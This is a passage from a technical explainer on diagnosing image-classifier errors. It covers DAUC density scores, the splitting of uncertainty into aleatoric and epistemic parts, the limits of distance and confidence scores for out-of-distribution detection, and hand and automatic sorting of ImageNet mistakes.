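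Steps 2 and 4 both use the Gaussian kernel density described earlier, with a bandwidth of 1 and without the constant factor. For a set of images $S$ and an input $x$, it is

$$p(x \mid S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x' \in S} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2}\right)$$

The entry $P_{a,b}(x)$ of the confusion density matrix is this density for the validation images of true class $a$ and predicted class $b$. An ordinary confusion matrix gives one set of counts for the whole dataset, but this matrix has different values for every input. If the network predicts class $\hat c$, the three scores are

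$$T_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1}{p(x \mid \text{training set})} \qquad T_{\text{boundary}} = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,c}(x) \qquad T_{\text{mistake}} = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,\hat c}(x)$$

The boundary score is high near correctly classified examples of other classes. The misclassification score is high near examples that the network wrongly assigned to the class it now predicts.

DAUC compares feature vectors rather than probability vectors and, like the five cases of Bilgin and Gunestas, uses the softmax output only to find the predicted class.

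Suppose a network classifies pictures as either cats or dogs and predicts "cat" for a new picture, and each group contains a single example. If the correctly classified dog is at distance 1, the boundary score is $\exp(-0.5)$, or 0.607. If the dog mistaken for a cat is at distance 0.5, the misclassification score is $\exp(-0.125)$, or 0.882. If instead every training and validation example is at distance 5, every density is about 3.7 in a million. The boundary and misclassification scores are then negligible, but the OOD score is about 268,000.

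If an input exceeds both the boundary and misclassification thresholds, fine-tuning may help, as with other boundary cases. If it exceeds only the misclassification threshold, Sun and colleagues think the network probably needs different features or different training data.

### Tests on artificial data

The Two-Smiles demonstration shows why the third category is useful. Sun and colleagues took two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and placed a small cluster beyond each half-moon. They then trained a classifier that could only draw a straight line. It misclassified both clusters, even though they lay well away from the line, where such a classifier is confident. DAUC marked these clusters as regions of repeated mistakes, the points along the line as boundary cases, and two further clusters absent from the training data as OOD.

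They also tested DAUC on Dirty-MNIST and a similar dataset, Dirty-CIFAR-10. The table gives F1 scores averaged over eight runs. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of real cases that the method finds) and is 1 if both are perfect.

| Category | Dirty-MNIST | Dirty-CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Boundary | 0.961 | 0.887 |
| Misclassification region | 0.924 | 0.705 |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) results come from easy tests. In Dirty-MNIST, the OOD images were clothing among digits, and two standard outlier detectors also scored about 1.000. In Dirty-CIFAR-10, the OOD images were handwritten digits among colour photographs. Neither test includes a hard case like the dogs shown to a network trained on cats.

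The true boundary cases in the test were the artificial ambiguous images. Sun and colleagues put the clear digits at about 15% of the Dirty-MNIST test images, and the clothing made up another 9%. That would leave about three quarters ambiguous, so labelling every image a boundary case would already score about 0.86. The test also covers only images that are ambiguous to people, so it doesn't show whether DAUC recognises a clear picture that the network confuses with another class, such as the curled-up dog.

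The reported misclassification score is higher than it would be in use. Sun and colleagues measured a precision of 0.918 on a Dirty-MNIST test set in which half the images were errors. The detector's precision would be about 0.74 if 20% were errors, which is close to the network's actual error rate, and about 0.37 if 5% were. The Dirty-CIFAR-10 result is weak regardless. If that test set was also half errors, flagging every image would have scored 0.667, only slightly less than DAUC's 0.705.

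### Comparing uncertainty methods and retraining

Sun and colleagues designed DAUC to explain what other uncertainty methods flag, and they used it to compare three of them:

- Deep ensembles combine the predictions of several separately trained networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off.
- Bayesian neural networks learn a range of plausible values for each weight.

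Clothing made up almost all of the 5% of Dirty-MNIST images that the ensemble was most uncertain about. Dropout did worst, and some clothing was among the images it was most certain about. Sun and colleagues suggest that extreme inputs can push the network to the same output whichever parts are switched off. Dropout also did worst in the Dirty-CIFAR-10 test. The Bayesian network had fewer foreign images than the ensemble among its most uncertain cases, but most foreign images were still in its more uncertain half.

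They also used the categories to improve predictions. They took the test inputs that exceeded both the boundary and misclassification thresholds, kept only the training examples most similar to them, and trained a new model on those examples. On three tables of numerical data and on Dirty-MNIST, accuracy on the selected inputs rose as they discarded more of the training data, until too little was left.

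This improvement is weak evidence that the categories are right. The models for the three tables were linear, and a line fitted to one neighbourhood will often fit it better than one fitted to all the data. On the tables, the same procedure also helped with inputs that exceeded only one of the thresholds. A test of the diagnosis would need to check whether each category improves most with its own remedy.

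### Weaknesses in the scores

Because DAUC averages over each group, one mistake can weigh as much as thousands of correct predictions. Suppose the network has mistaken only one validation dog for a cat, and a new picture classified as "cat" lies at distance 0.5 from that dog. The misclassification score is 0.882, even if 1,000 correctly classified cats are equally close and "cat" was therefore right for 1,000 of the 1,001 nearby images. If the network had made 99 more such mistakes, all far from the new picture, the score would fall to about 0.009. A more accurate network has smaller groups of mistakes, so each mistake affects the score more.

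A local error rate would avoid this by adding up the kernel values of all nearby validation images classified as "cat" and computing the share that comes from misclassified ones. In the example with 1,000 cats, that share would be about 0.1%.

The misclassification score also doesn't count the opposite mistake. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, and the nearest validation image is a cat that it classified as a dog, this neighbour affects neither the boundary score nor the misclassification score. The nearest neighbour in the Iris example was such a case.

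DAUC calls an input OOD if its density is no higher than that of the most isolated training image, so the threshold depends on a single example. In Sun and colleagues' formula, each training image's density includes its own kernel value, which is 1 because its distance from itself is 0. A new input has no such term. If it lies at distance 1 from an isolated training image and far from all the others, its kernel values add up to about 0.607, less than any training image's total, so DAUC flags it even though it is close to a training image.

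Leaving out the training image's own kernel creates the opposite problem, a threshold that is too loose. If the most isolated training image is a distance of 5 from its nearest neighbour, a new input could be almost that far from every training image and still pass. One odd or mislabelled image would then determine the threshold for all inputs. A threshold that lets 95% of held-out ordinary images pass, as in the familiarity scores described earlier, depends much less on any single image.

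The comparison of uncertainty methods set the other two thresholds to select the 20% of test inputs with the highest scores, because the network misclassified about 20% of the validation images. This labels a fifth of the inputs even if all are easy, and an image's category can change when the other images in the batch change.

DAUC sorts only inputs that another method has already flagged as uncertain. If dropout flagged the inputs, some of the clothing would never reach DAUC. Once the true labels are known, an engineer can drop this restriction and compute the three scores for every error, including the confident ones.

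### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

DDU and DAUC calculate unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately. A more common approach uses the ensemble formula above to split a single number, treating the average entropy of the individual predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. If the split worked, an engineer could make both diagnoses from the softmax outputs of a few networks, without measuring distances.

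In practice, the two parts tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two parts. A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking the images by either part gives the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula is partly responsible. Suppose four of five networks give "cat" a probability of 1 for a picture, while the fifth gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.098. The average of the five entropies is 0.065, which leaves 0.033 for the mutual information. The formula therefore classes about two thirds of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although four of the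 five predictions have zero entropy.

With two classes and five networks, no other set of predictions with the same total uncertainty has a smaller aleatoric part. So under this formula, the epistemic part must be smaller than the aleatoric part when the networks are very confident. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in tests by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Adding more networks to the ensemble reduced the problem.

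Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is real, because ambiguous images are often also rare in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated data for which they could calculate the true uncertainties. By one common definition, the true correlation was 0.42, and the estimates exceeded it by less than the earlier work suggested. But they studied the prediction of numbers, not classes, so their finding doesn't overturn the ImageNet result.

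Calculating the two scores separately works better. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis distance with the entropy of an ordinary network and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between them. The entropy had some relation to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and the distance had almost none. This supports the basic design of DDU, despite its poor result in the same benchmark. However, a low correlation doesn't prove that each score measures the right thing, since a random number would also have a low correlation with the entropy. The Mahalanobis score was the best detector of corrupted images only at the level of corruption used to tune it, and it lost its lead at the next level.

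Distance can also miss a real difference between two datasets. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether they could recognise red ones from their chemical measurements. The Mahalanobis distance did this with an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC fell to 0.54 when the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine could still separate them with an AUROC of 0.95. The red wines had unusual combinations of measurements that the distance did not detect.

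Another option is to train the network to produce two separate estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one output to predict errors and another to predict label ambiguity. It reports a much lower correlation between them on five datasets, with no loss of accuracy. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies networks that first predict human-readable concepts. It reports that the epistemic estimate was higher for errors than for correct predictions, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for both.

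These results show that the estimates can differ, but an engineer working on the pet flap needs a different split. An output that predicts errors will flag both the infrared cat and a kind of dog that the network often gets wrong, so the engineer can't tell from it which of the two problems caused the alarm.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with facial expressions, notes that estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity both rise when images are corrupted. It therefore checks each against an outside signal, using disagreement between annotators for ambiguity and a known change in the data for unfamiliarity. Annotator disagreement can't reveal every case of class confusion, though, because a network can also confuse classes in images that are clear to people.

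## When distance and confidence give the wrong diagnosis

A distance or a probability vector describes how a network responds to an input. An engineer who reads a large distance as "nothing like this was in the training data" goes a step further and makes a claim about where the input came from. Li and colleagues argue that this step is unsound, and that no refinement of the scores can repair it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

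1. Training gives a classifier a reason to learn features that separate its known classes, but no reason to learn features that separate those classes from anything else.
2. Distance and confidence scores depend only on the features the network has learned.
3. A new object can share its features with a known class, and then no such score can tell them apart.
4. Even when some features do differ, which ones differ depends on the new object. Nobody knows this at training time, so a distance score has to weigh the features by a general rule.
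5. Confidence measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels. That choice can be hard for an ordinary input and easy for a foreign one.

They conclude that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A network can still learn more features than its task requires, especially if it has already been trained on other data, so experiments are needed to show how often new objects coincide with known ones.

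Li and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to make the point. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is foreign, the probability that an input with features $z$ is foreign is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid z) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(z)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(z) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

A familiarity score can at best estimate $p_{\text{in}}$, the density of ordinary inputs. Suppose 5% of the pictures at the pet flap show unknown animals, and 1% of ordinary pictures fall in a certain region of feature space. If 0.1% of the pictures of unknown animals fall there too, a picture in that region has a 0.5% chance of showing an unknown animal. If 20% of them do, the chance is 51%, even though the familiarity score is the same.

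### A new object with familiar features

The network that placed dogs among its cats, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.537, was 95% accurate on its three known classes. Confidence can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. It confidently classified clear pictures of them as trucks, and its top probabilities for the dogs were almost indistinguishable from those for real trucks.

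To measure how much of the problem comes from shared features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ordinary and foreign feature vectors. A real detector has no foreign examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as an upper limit for any distance score. They tested four ImageNet networks on three foreign collections: new object classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals (iNaturalist). On the difficult collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

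That claim is too strong for a linear classifier. If known classes lie around the outside of feature space and new objects lie in the middle, as in the plots that Dietterich and Guyer describe, a distance score can separate them even though no flat boundary can. The remaining error is therefore better treated as an estimate of feature overlap, which may be too high.

Part of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle came from features that don't help distinguish foreign images from ordinary ones. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and foreign images differ from ordinary ones by three standard deviations in just one of them. The squared distance averages 100 for ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 109 for foreign images, so most foreign images look ordinary. If the distance is computed from the one useful feature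 alone, its square averages 1 for ordinary images and 10 for foreign ones.

Li and colleagues looked for the useful directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to ordinary and foreign features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two Vision Transformers. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on the textures and iNaturalist.

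Finding a direction in which a misclassified image is unusual does not by itself explain the error. With hundreds of features, a search will find such a direction for almost any image, including those the network classifies correctly.

A low AUROC can also come from a flaw in the benchmark. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a flaw by accident while auditing a detector that was supposed to flag memos among scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. The network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar, but the benchmark labelled them as unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

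This flaw probably doesn't account for the low scores on standard benchmarks. Balachandran devised a test for it and ran the test on 24 combinations of a network and a standard dataset pair. It flagged only one, in which the dataset pair is difficult but not flawed. The corrected experiments, made independently of Li and colleagues, are consistent with their argument. In 19 settings without the flaw, a classifier given the OOD labels separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic absent from training, the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.882. The preprint is by a single independent researcher, but the experiments cover documents and text as well as photographs.

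The argument applies less broadly to explaining errors than to detecting OOD inputs. If a dog lands among the cats in feature space, the low distance correctly indicates that the network represents it much like the cats in the training data, which helps explain the output "cat". The mistake is to infer from the low distance that the training data must have contained dogs.

The wrong inference can still lead to the wrong repair. A short distance and a confident prediction suggest that the network has enough data of this kind, but a network that was not trained on dogs needs pictures of dogs and a class for them. That is the usual remedy for an unfamiliar input, even though the dog's features resemble those in the training data. Class confusion is also the wrong diagnosis, because it involves two classes that the network has learned. To choose the repair, an engineer has to check whether the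 true class was in the training data, using the list of classes rather than a score.

### Ordinary images with several valid labels

When a photograph shows a cat and a dog side by side, a probability vector of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for cat, dog and truck is a sensible output. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one kind of object but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used annotations in which people had marked every label that applied, and found that networks' predictions were much less certain for photographs with several valid labels than for the others.

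These photographs come from the same distribution as the training data. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A detector that treats a split vector as a sign of an out-of-distribution image will therefore reject many photographs that are unusual only because they contain a second object. Reading the split as class confusion can be equally wrong, since a network that gives both objects a high probability may still separate cats from dogs well. In that case the fault is in the labelling scheme, and more training on cats and dogs would not help.

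In the opposite case, an image is foreign to the training data, but the network easily picks a label for it. All the confidence scores performed at about chance level on "Striped", a category in the texture collection, probably because stripes are strong evidence for a few ImageNet classes, such as zebras. Some of the confident predictions may be correct, because the audit that Rabinowitz and colleagues cite found ImageNet classes in a fifth of the texture images.

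Networks also commonly make confident predictions for foreign images other than stripes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the three foreign collections, using thresholds that 95% of ordinary images passed. When the threshold was on the top softmax probability, an average of 66.5% of the foreign images also passed.

### Combined scores, larger networks and ensembles

Combining distance with confidence helps only in some cases, even though the two seem to have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the top softmax probability on a common scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on the textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A new object that shares its features with a known class tends to get both a short distance and a confident prediction, so adding the second score doesn't help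 detect it.

Larger networks with more varied training help. The largest in the comparison was a version of DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained on a very large collection of internet images. At the same 95% setting, it accepted 56.2% of the ImageNet-OOD images by top probability, compared with 77.4% for a ResNet-50. But the linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% on its features. Some other networks improved abruptly because their earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. These networks had already seen the images, even though the images were still OOD for the final classification task.

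Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples from outside the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

They argue that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can't measure how foreign an input is, because it reflects uncertainty about the right weights. With unlimited training data, they say, this uncertainty would vanish, but foreign inputs would still exist. In an experiment, they kept a network's features fixed and estimated the uncertainty in a final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the estimated uncertainty shrank and detection of foreign inputs got worse.

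This argument is easier to make for a single linear layer than for an entire network, because enough ordinary data can determine all of the layer's weights. Even unlimited photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks might not determine how an entire network responds to a hedgehog, and separately trained networks could keep disagreeing about it. In Young's example, only data from elsewhere can remove this uncertainty. The objection from shared features still applies to ensembles, however. If none of the networks has learned to tell dogs from cats, they may all agree on "cat".

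### Near-certain predictions far from the training data

Point B in the earlier two-feature example was far from both classes, yet the network gave it a probability of 0.9997 for "cat". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that almost every direction in input space leads to such points. The theorem covers ReLU networks, the common type in which the units between layers replace negative numbers with zero.

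A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger factor $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line, and because the regions are convex and finite in number, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

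$$\ell_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, and its softmax probability approaches 1. In a network with two classes and a lead of $0.3\alpha$, the probability is 0.57 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 30$. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, which is true of practically any trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only moves the effect further out.

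Distance has an advantage here because the logits can grow without limit only if the feature vector does too, so a Mahalanobis score will eventually flag the input. The $k$-th neighbour score ignores the vector's length, so it may miss the input.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network gave one class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor needed was only 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the resulting images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. But in a similar experiment that forced the values back into the valid range, the networks still gave more than 98% of the images a probability above 95%.

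They also trained networks to assign every class the same probability when shown noise, including the noise that raised confidence most. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average top probability on pictures of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, it stayed at 0.76. Training on noise seems to correct the network's response to images that have little in common with the training data, but not to new objects in ordinary photographs.

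The top softmax probability detects foreign images surprisingly well, given how confident networks can be far from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that this probability's AUROC on common benchmarks is usually between 0.75 and 0.99, and that methods designed to detect such images typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The paper attributes the top probability's success to two tendencies of trained networks.

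One explanation is that the network acts as a filter. Its last layers respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes, and a foreign image rarely contains these patterns at full strength or in the usual combination. Pearce and colleagues tested this by feeding a digit network about 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels. The images it classified most confidently contained recognisable traces of digits.

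The other tendency is for the classes' weight vectors to end up about equally long and spread evenly in all directions. A weak or unusual feature vector then tends to fall between them, where confidence is low. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the weights in uneven arrangements, a network trained on three digits was still at least 99.2% accurate, but its AUROC for detecting clothing fell from 0.986 to between 0.695 and 0.736.

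They combine the two tendencies in a simplified formula for the top probability with $K$ classes:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right)}$$

The length of the feature vector, $\lVert z\rVert$, measures how strongly the familiar patterns appear, and $\cos\theta$ measures how closely the vector's direction matches the nearest class. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a probability of 0.9996. If the length falls to 4, the probability is 0.86, and if the cosine also falls to 0.5, it is 0.56. But with a cosine of 0.5 and a length of 10, the probability is still 0.98, so strong features in an unusual combination can produce a confident error.

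Pearce and colleagues object that Hein's theorem relies on magnified inputs, which don't occur among images with a limited brightness range. The noise images that Hein and colleagues forced back into that range weaken this objection. The two accounts are compatible if one distinguishes inputs found by deliberate search from inputs a camera is likely to produce. Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to the second kind.

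They also estimated which cause of failure matters more. For networks trained on one of five small datasets and tested on the other four, the average AUROC was 0.884 for the entropy of the softmax output and 0.926 for a density estimate on the same features. They attributed this difference of 4.2 percentage points to confident predictions away from the training data and to ambiguous training images. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to foreign images whose features overlap with ordinary ones. These are averages, but the two figures were 9.7 and 1.5 points on the clothing dataset and 2.0 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

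Overlap probably accounts for less than 7.4 points, because the calculation assumes that the density estimate has no errors of its own. Experiments by Li and colleagues show how much irrelevant features can degrade a distance score even when the useful ones are present. The density estimate was almost perfect with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but the test only involved distinguishing subjects as different as flowers, pets and satellite images.

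### OOD inputs that the network classifies correctly

An input with a changed appearance can be OOD and still be classified correctly, as the brightened CIFAR-10 images showed, whereas an input from a new class is always misclassified. Guérin and colleagues point out that a monitor makes the system less available when it rejects correctly classified OOD inputs, and less safe when it accepts misclassified in-distribution inputs. They conclude from tests with 27 foreign datasets and two networks that good OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that the best OOD detector may not be the best error detector.

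Distance also can't fully explain the errors, because the network still classified most of the brightened images correctly. At double brightness, it misclassified 19.6% of the images, compared with 6.3% of the originals. If most of the original errors remained errors, the brightening did not cause about a third of the mistakes on the brightened images, even though all of these images were equally "shifted".

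A language example from Li and colleagues raises the same issue. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a network trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% setting, a test based on the network's top probability accepted 95.6% of these pairs, which they count as a failure. But the new pairs have the same three possible answers, so the network may have been right about many of them. Where it was right, its confidence was justified, wherever the sentences came from. Li and colleagues recommend deciding whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of foreign images, it detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

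*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) is a monitor designed to detect wrong predictions instead of OOD inputs. For each class, it collects the feature vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly and keeps those in the densest regions. It then sets a threshold in the range where the distances among these vectors overlap with their distances to misclassified images of the same class. When the network predicts that class for a new image, SENA raises an alarm if the image's average distance to the stored vectors exceeds the threshold.

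The test covered 38 combinations of dataset and disturbance, and counted an alarm as correct only if the prediction was wrong. On new classes, SENA tied for the best average rank with another monitor based on the network's features, ahead of the three confidence scores. On images with changes such as altered brightness or contrast, it did about as well as two of the confidence scores and raised many false alarms. For house numbers with increased contrast, its alarms correlated with the actual errors at 0.28 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.46 for the top softmax probability. These results would be expected if SENA still mainly measures unfamiliarity, which coincides with error for new classes but not for changes of appearance.

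Part of the problem may be which past mistakes SENA uses. Its threshold for "cat" depends on cats that the network took for something else, but when the network wrongly predicts "cat", the image shows something else, such as a dog. Dogs that the network had mistaken for cats would be a better guide, and DAUC's misclassification score uses those. Ferreira and colleagues also found that the feature vectors of wrong predictions can be very similar to those of correct ones, sometimes more similar than the correct ones are to each other, so no distance threshold will catch those errors.

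### Four combinations of distance and confidence

An engineer can sort misclassified inputs into four groups by whether the feature vector is near or far from the training data and whether the probability vector has one clear peak or is split between classes. The grouping depends on the chosen scores and thresholds, and an input's group does not establish where the input came from.

| Feature vector | Probability vector | What one can conclude | Causes that remain open |
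|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Peaked | The network treats the input like a typical training example and strongly prefers one class | A new class with familiar features; reliance on the background; a new detail that the network ignores; wrong labels |
| Near | Split | The network's features don't settle the choice between the leading classes | Poor features for telling the classes apart; a truly ambiguous image; several objects in one picture; noisy training labels; a new object that falls between known classes |
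| Far | Peaked | The input is unusual in some of the network's features, and the high probability is weak evidence for the predicted class | A new class; a changed appearance; a rare but ordinary example; an unusual feature that had no part in the error |
| Far | Split | The input is unusual, and no class has a clear lead | A new class; a changed appearance; an ambiguous image that also happens to be rare; two known classes that the network would confuse even in ordinary conditions |

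## Testing whether a diagnosis explains the error

Suppose an engineer finds that the curled-up dog at the pet flap has a split probability vector and lies close to the training data, and concludes that class confusion explains the mistake. This conclusion could be a claim about association, that errors show this pattern more often than correct predictions do. It could be a claim about cause, that the mistake would disappear if the network learned to separate curled-up dogs from curled-up cats. Or it could be a claim about use, that the diagnosis helps people understand the network well enough to predict its behaviour. Each claim can be true when the others are false. For example, split vectors might accompany errors only because both are common in dim light, and people can find a false explanation convincing.

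To test whether a pattern is associated with errors, the engineer has to compute the same scores for correct predictions. A pattern that appears in 60% of errors is informative if it appears in 5% of correct predictions, but barely informative if it appears in 55% of them. To test for cause, the engineer has to change whatever the diagnosis blames and check whether the error remains. To test whether the diagnosis is useful, the engineer could give it to some people and not to others, and compare how well the two groups judge new predictions.

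### ImageNet errors sorted by hand

A test for association is more convincing if someone has judged what went wrong without relying on the scores. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every apparent mistake that a Vision Transformer with 3 billion weights made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had listed several valid labels for many of these photographs, but the network still gave 676 answers that were not on the lists. A panel of five people reviewed these answers and discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

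The panel decided that 298 of the 676 were not clear errors, because either the network was right, the case was doubtful, or the official label was faulty. It sorted the other 378 into four categories. The last column of the table shows how these categories correspond to the two diagnoses.

| Category | Example | Number | Share of 676 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a clear error | A bee-fly labelled "bee", output "fly" | 298 | 44.1% | Neither |
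| Two similar classes | A wall clock, output "sundial" | 242 | 35.8% | Class confusion |
| Object outside the ImageNet classes | A chinchilla, output "hamster" | 54 | 8.0% | Unfamiliar by origin, but perhaps not to the network |
| Misleading context | A desk with a monitor and mouse, output "desktop computer" | 52 | 7.7% | Neither |
| Untypical member of its class | An unusual stove, output "hamper" | 30 | 4.4% | Unfamiliar |

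Class confusion fits about 36% of the apparent mistakes and unfamiliarity at most 12%, while more than half fit neither. Among the 378 clear errors, 64% fit class confusion, 22% fit unfamiliarity and 14% fit neither. A second network with a different set of mistakes had similar proportions.

These shares describe the errors but don't show that any category is associated with error, because the panel did not sort any correct predictions. The network may have classified many equally unusual stoves correctly. The panel also judged what the photographs show, not where they lie in feature space, so the network's features for the chinchilla may well resemble those for a hamster. The reviewers could see the network's top softmax probability, so their judgements were not fully independent of its confidence. A useful next step would be to compute familiarity scores and probability vectors for the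 378 errors and a sample of correct predictions, and compare them across the categories.

Class confusion was also spread across many pairs of classes. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 481 confusions between pairs, and most pairs occurred only once or twice. The two most common pairs occurred five times each, and one of them was the American chameleon and the green lizard. More training data for a handful of pairs would therefore fix only a small share of the errors.

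### Automatic sorting across 962 networks

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that assigns errors to the same four categories. After removing predictions that match another valid label, it tries the categories in a fixed order:

1. It checks whether the predicted class and a correct class belong to the same group of similar classes, using 161 groups that the researchers drew up by hand.
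2. It looks for objects outside the ImageNet classes by finding the ten most similar training images. If one of them belongs to the same group as the predicted class, the program checks whether a label from outside ImageNet fits the photograph better.
3. It checks the photograph against the panel's list of untypical examples.
4. It checks whether the predicted class often appears together with a class that is in the photograph.

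The program counts any remaining error as an unexplained failure. In the second step, it measures similarity with CLIP, a separate network trained on captioned images. The neighbours therefore show which images resemble the photograph, but not which images the classifier treats alike.

Missing labels explained up to 60% of a network's apparent errors. Among the rest, confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of errors on animals and other organisms, but at most 50% on man-made objects. For the best networks, misleading context explained up to 15% of the errors on objects. The share of unexplained failures fell as accuracy rose. The most likely diagnosis therefore depends on the kind of class and the network's accuracy.

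The program's results are more reliable for similar classes than for the other categories. It found no explanation for 62 of the 378 errors that the panel had sorted, and matched the panel's category for 73.1% of the others. Always answering "similar classes" would have matched 68.7% of them. The program identified only 7 of the panel's 52 cases of misleading context and 20 of its 54 objects outside ImageNet. When several categories fit, it chooses the least severe, which favours "similar classes". The panel's answers are also open to dispute. Peychev and colleagues inspected the 85 errors that the program and the panel had put in different categories, and considered the panel's choice clearly better for only 32.

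### Why a near neighbour may have had no influence

If a misclassified dog lies among training pictures of cats, it is tempting to say that those cats caused the output "cat". A direct test for one of them is to remove it, retrain the network and measure the change:

$$I_i = \ell(x, \hat y; \theta_{-i}) - \ell(x, \hat y; \theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the network's probability for the predicted class $\hat y$. The weights are $\theta$ after training on all the data and $\theta_{-i}$ after training without example $i$. If $I_i$ is positive, removing example $i$ from training makes the wrong answer less probable, so the example supported the error.

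A training example can have little influence because others are nearly identical to it. If the training data contain a hundred nearly identical images of curled-up cats, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might correct the error.

A near neighbour can also have little influence because the network already classifies it well. Retraining for every example is too expensive, so researchers estimate influence from gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, derive the product of two gradients for a classifier with a single softmax layer. Applied to the last layer of a larger network, it is

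$$g^\top g_i = (r^\top r_i)(z^\top z_i) \qquad r = p - e_y$$

The residual $r$ is the probability vector minus a vector with a 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The product depends on how similar the features are and how far each prediction is from its label.

In the invented example, one of the cats nearest to photograph D had the probability vector (0.56, 0.43, 0.01), so its residual has a length of about 0.62. The cat nearest to photograph F had the vector (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so its residual has a length of about 0.024. If each cat's features are equally similar to those of the photograph it is near, the cat near D could have about 25 times as much effect on the last layer because its residual is about 25 times as long. This estimate describes a small change at the end of training, so F's neighbours may still have shaped the network's features earlier.

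### Removal, retraining and repair

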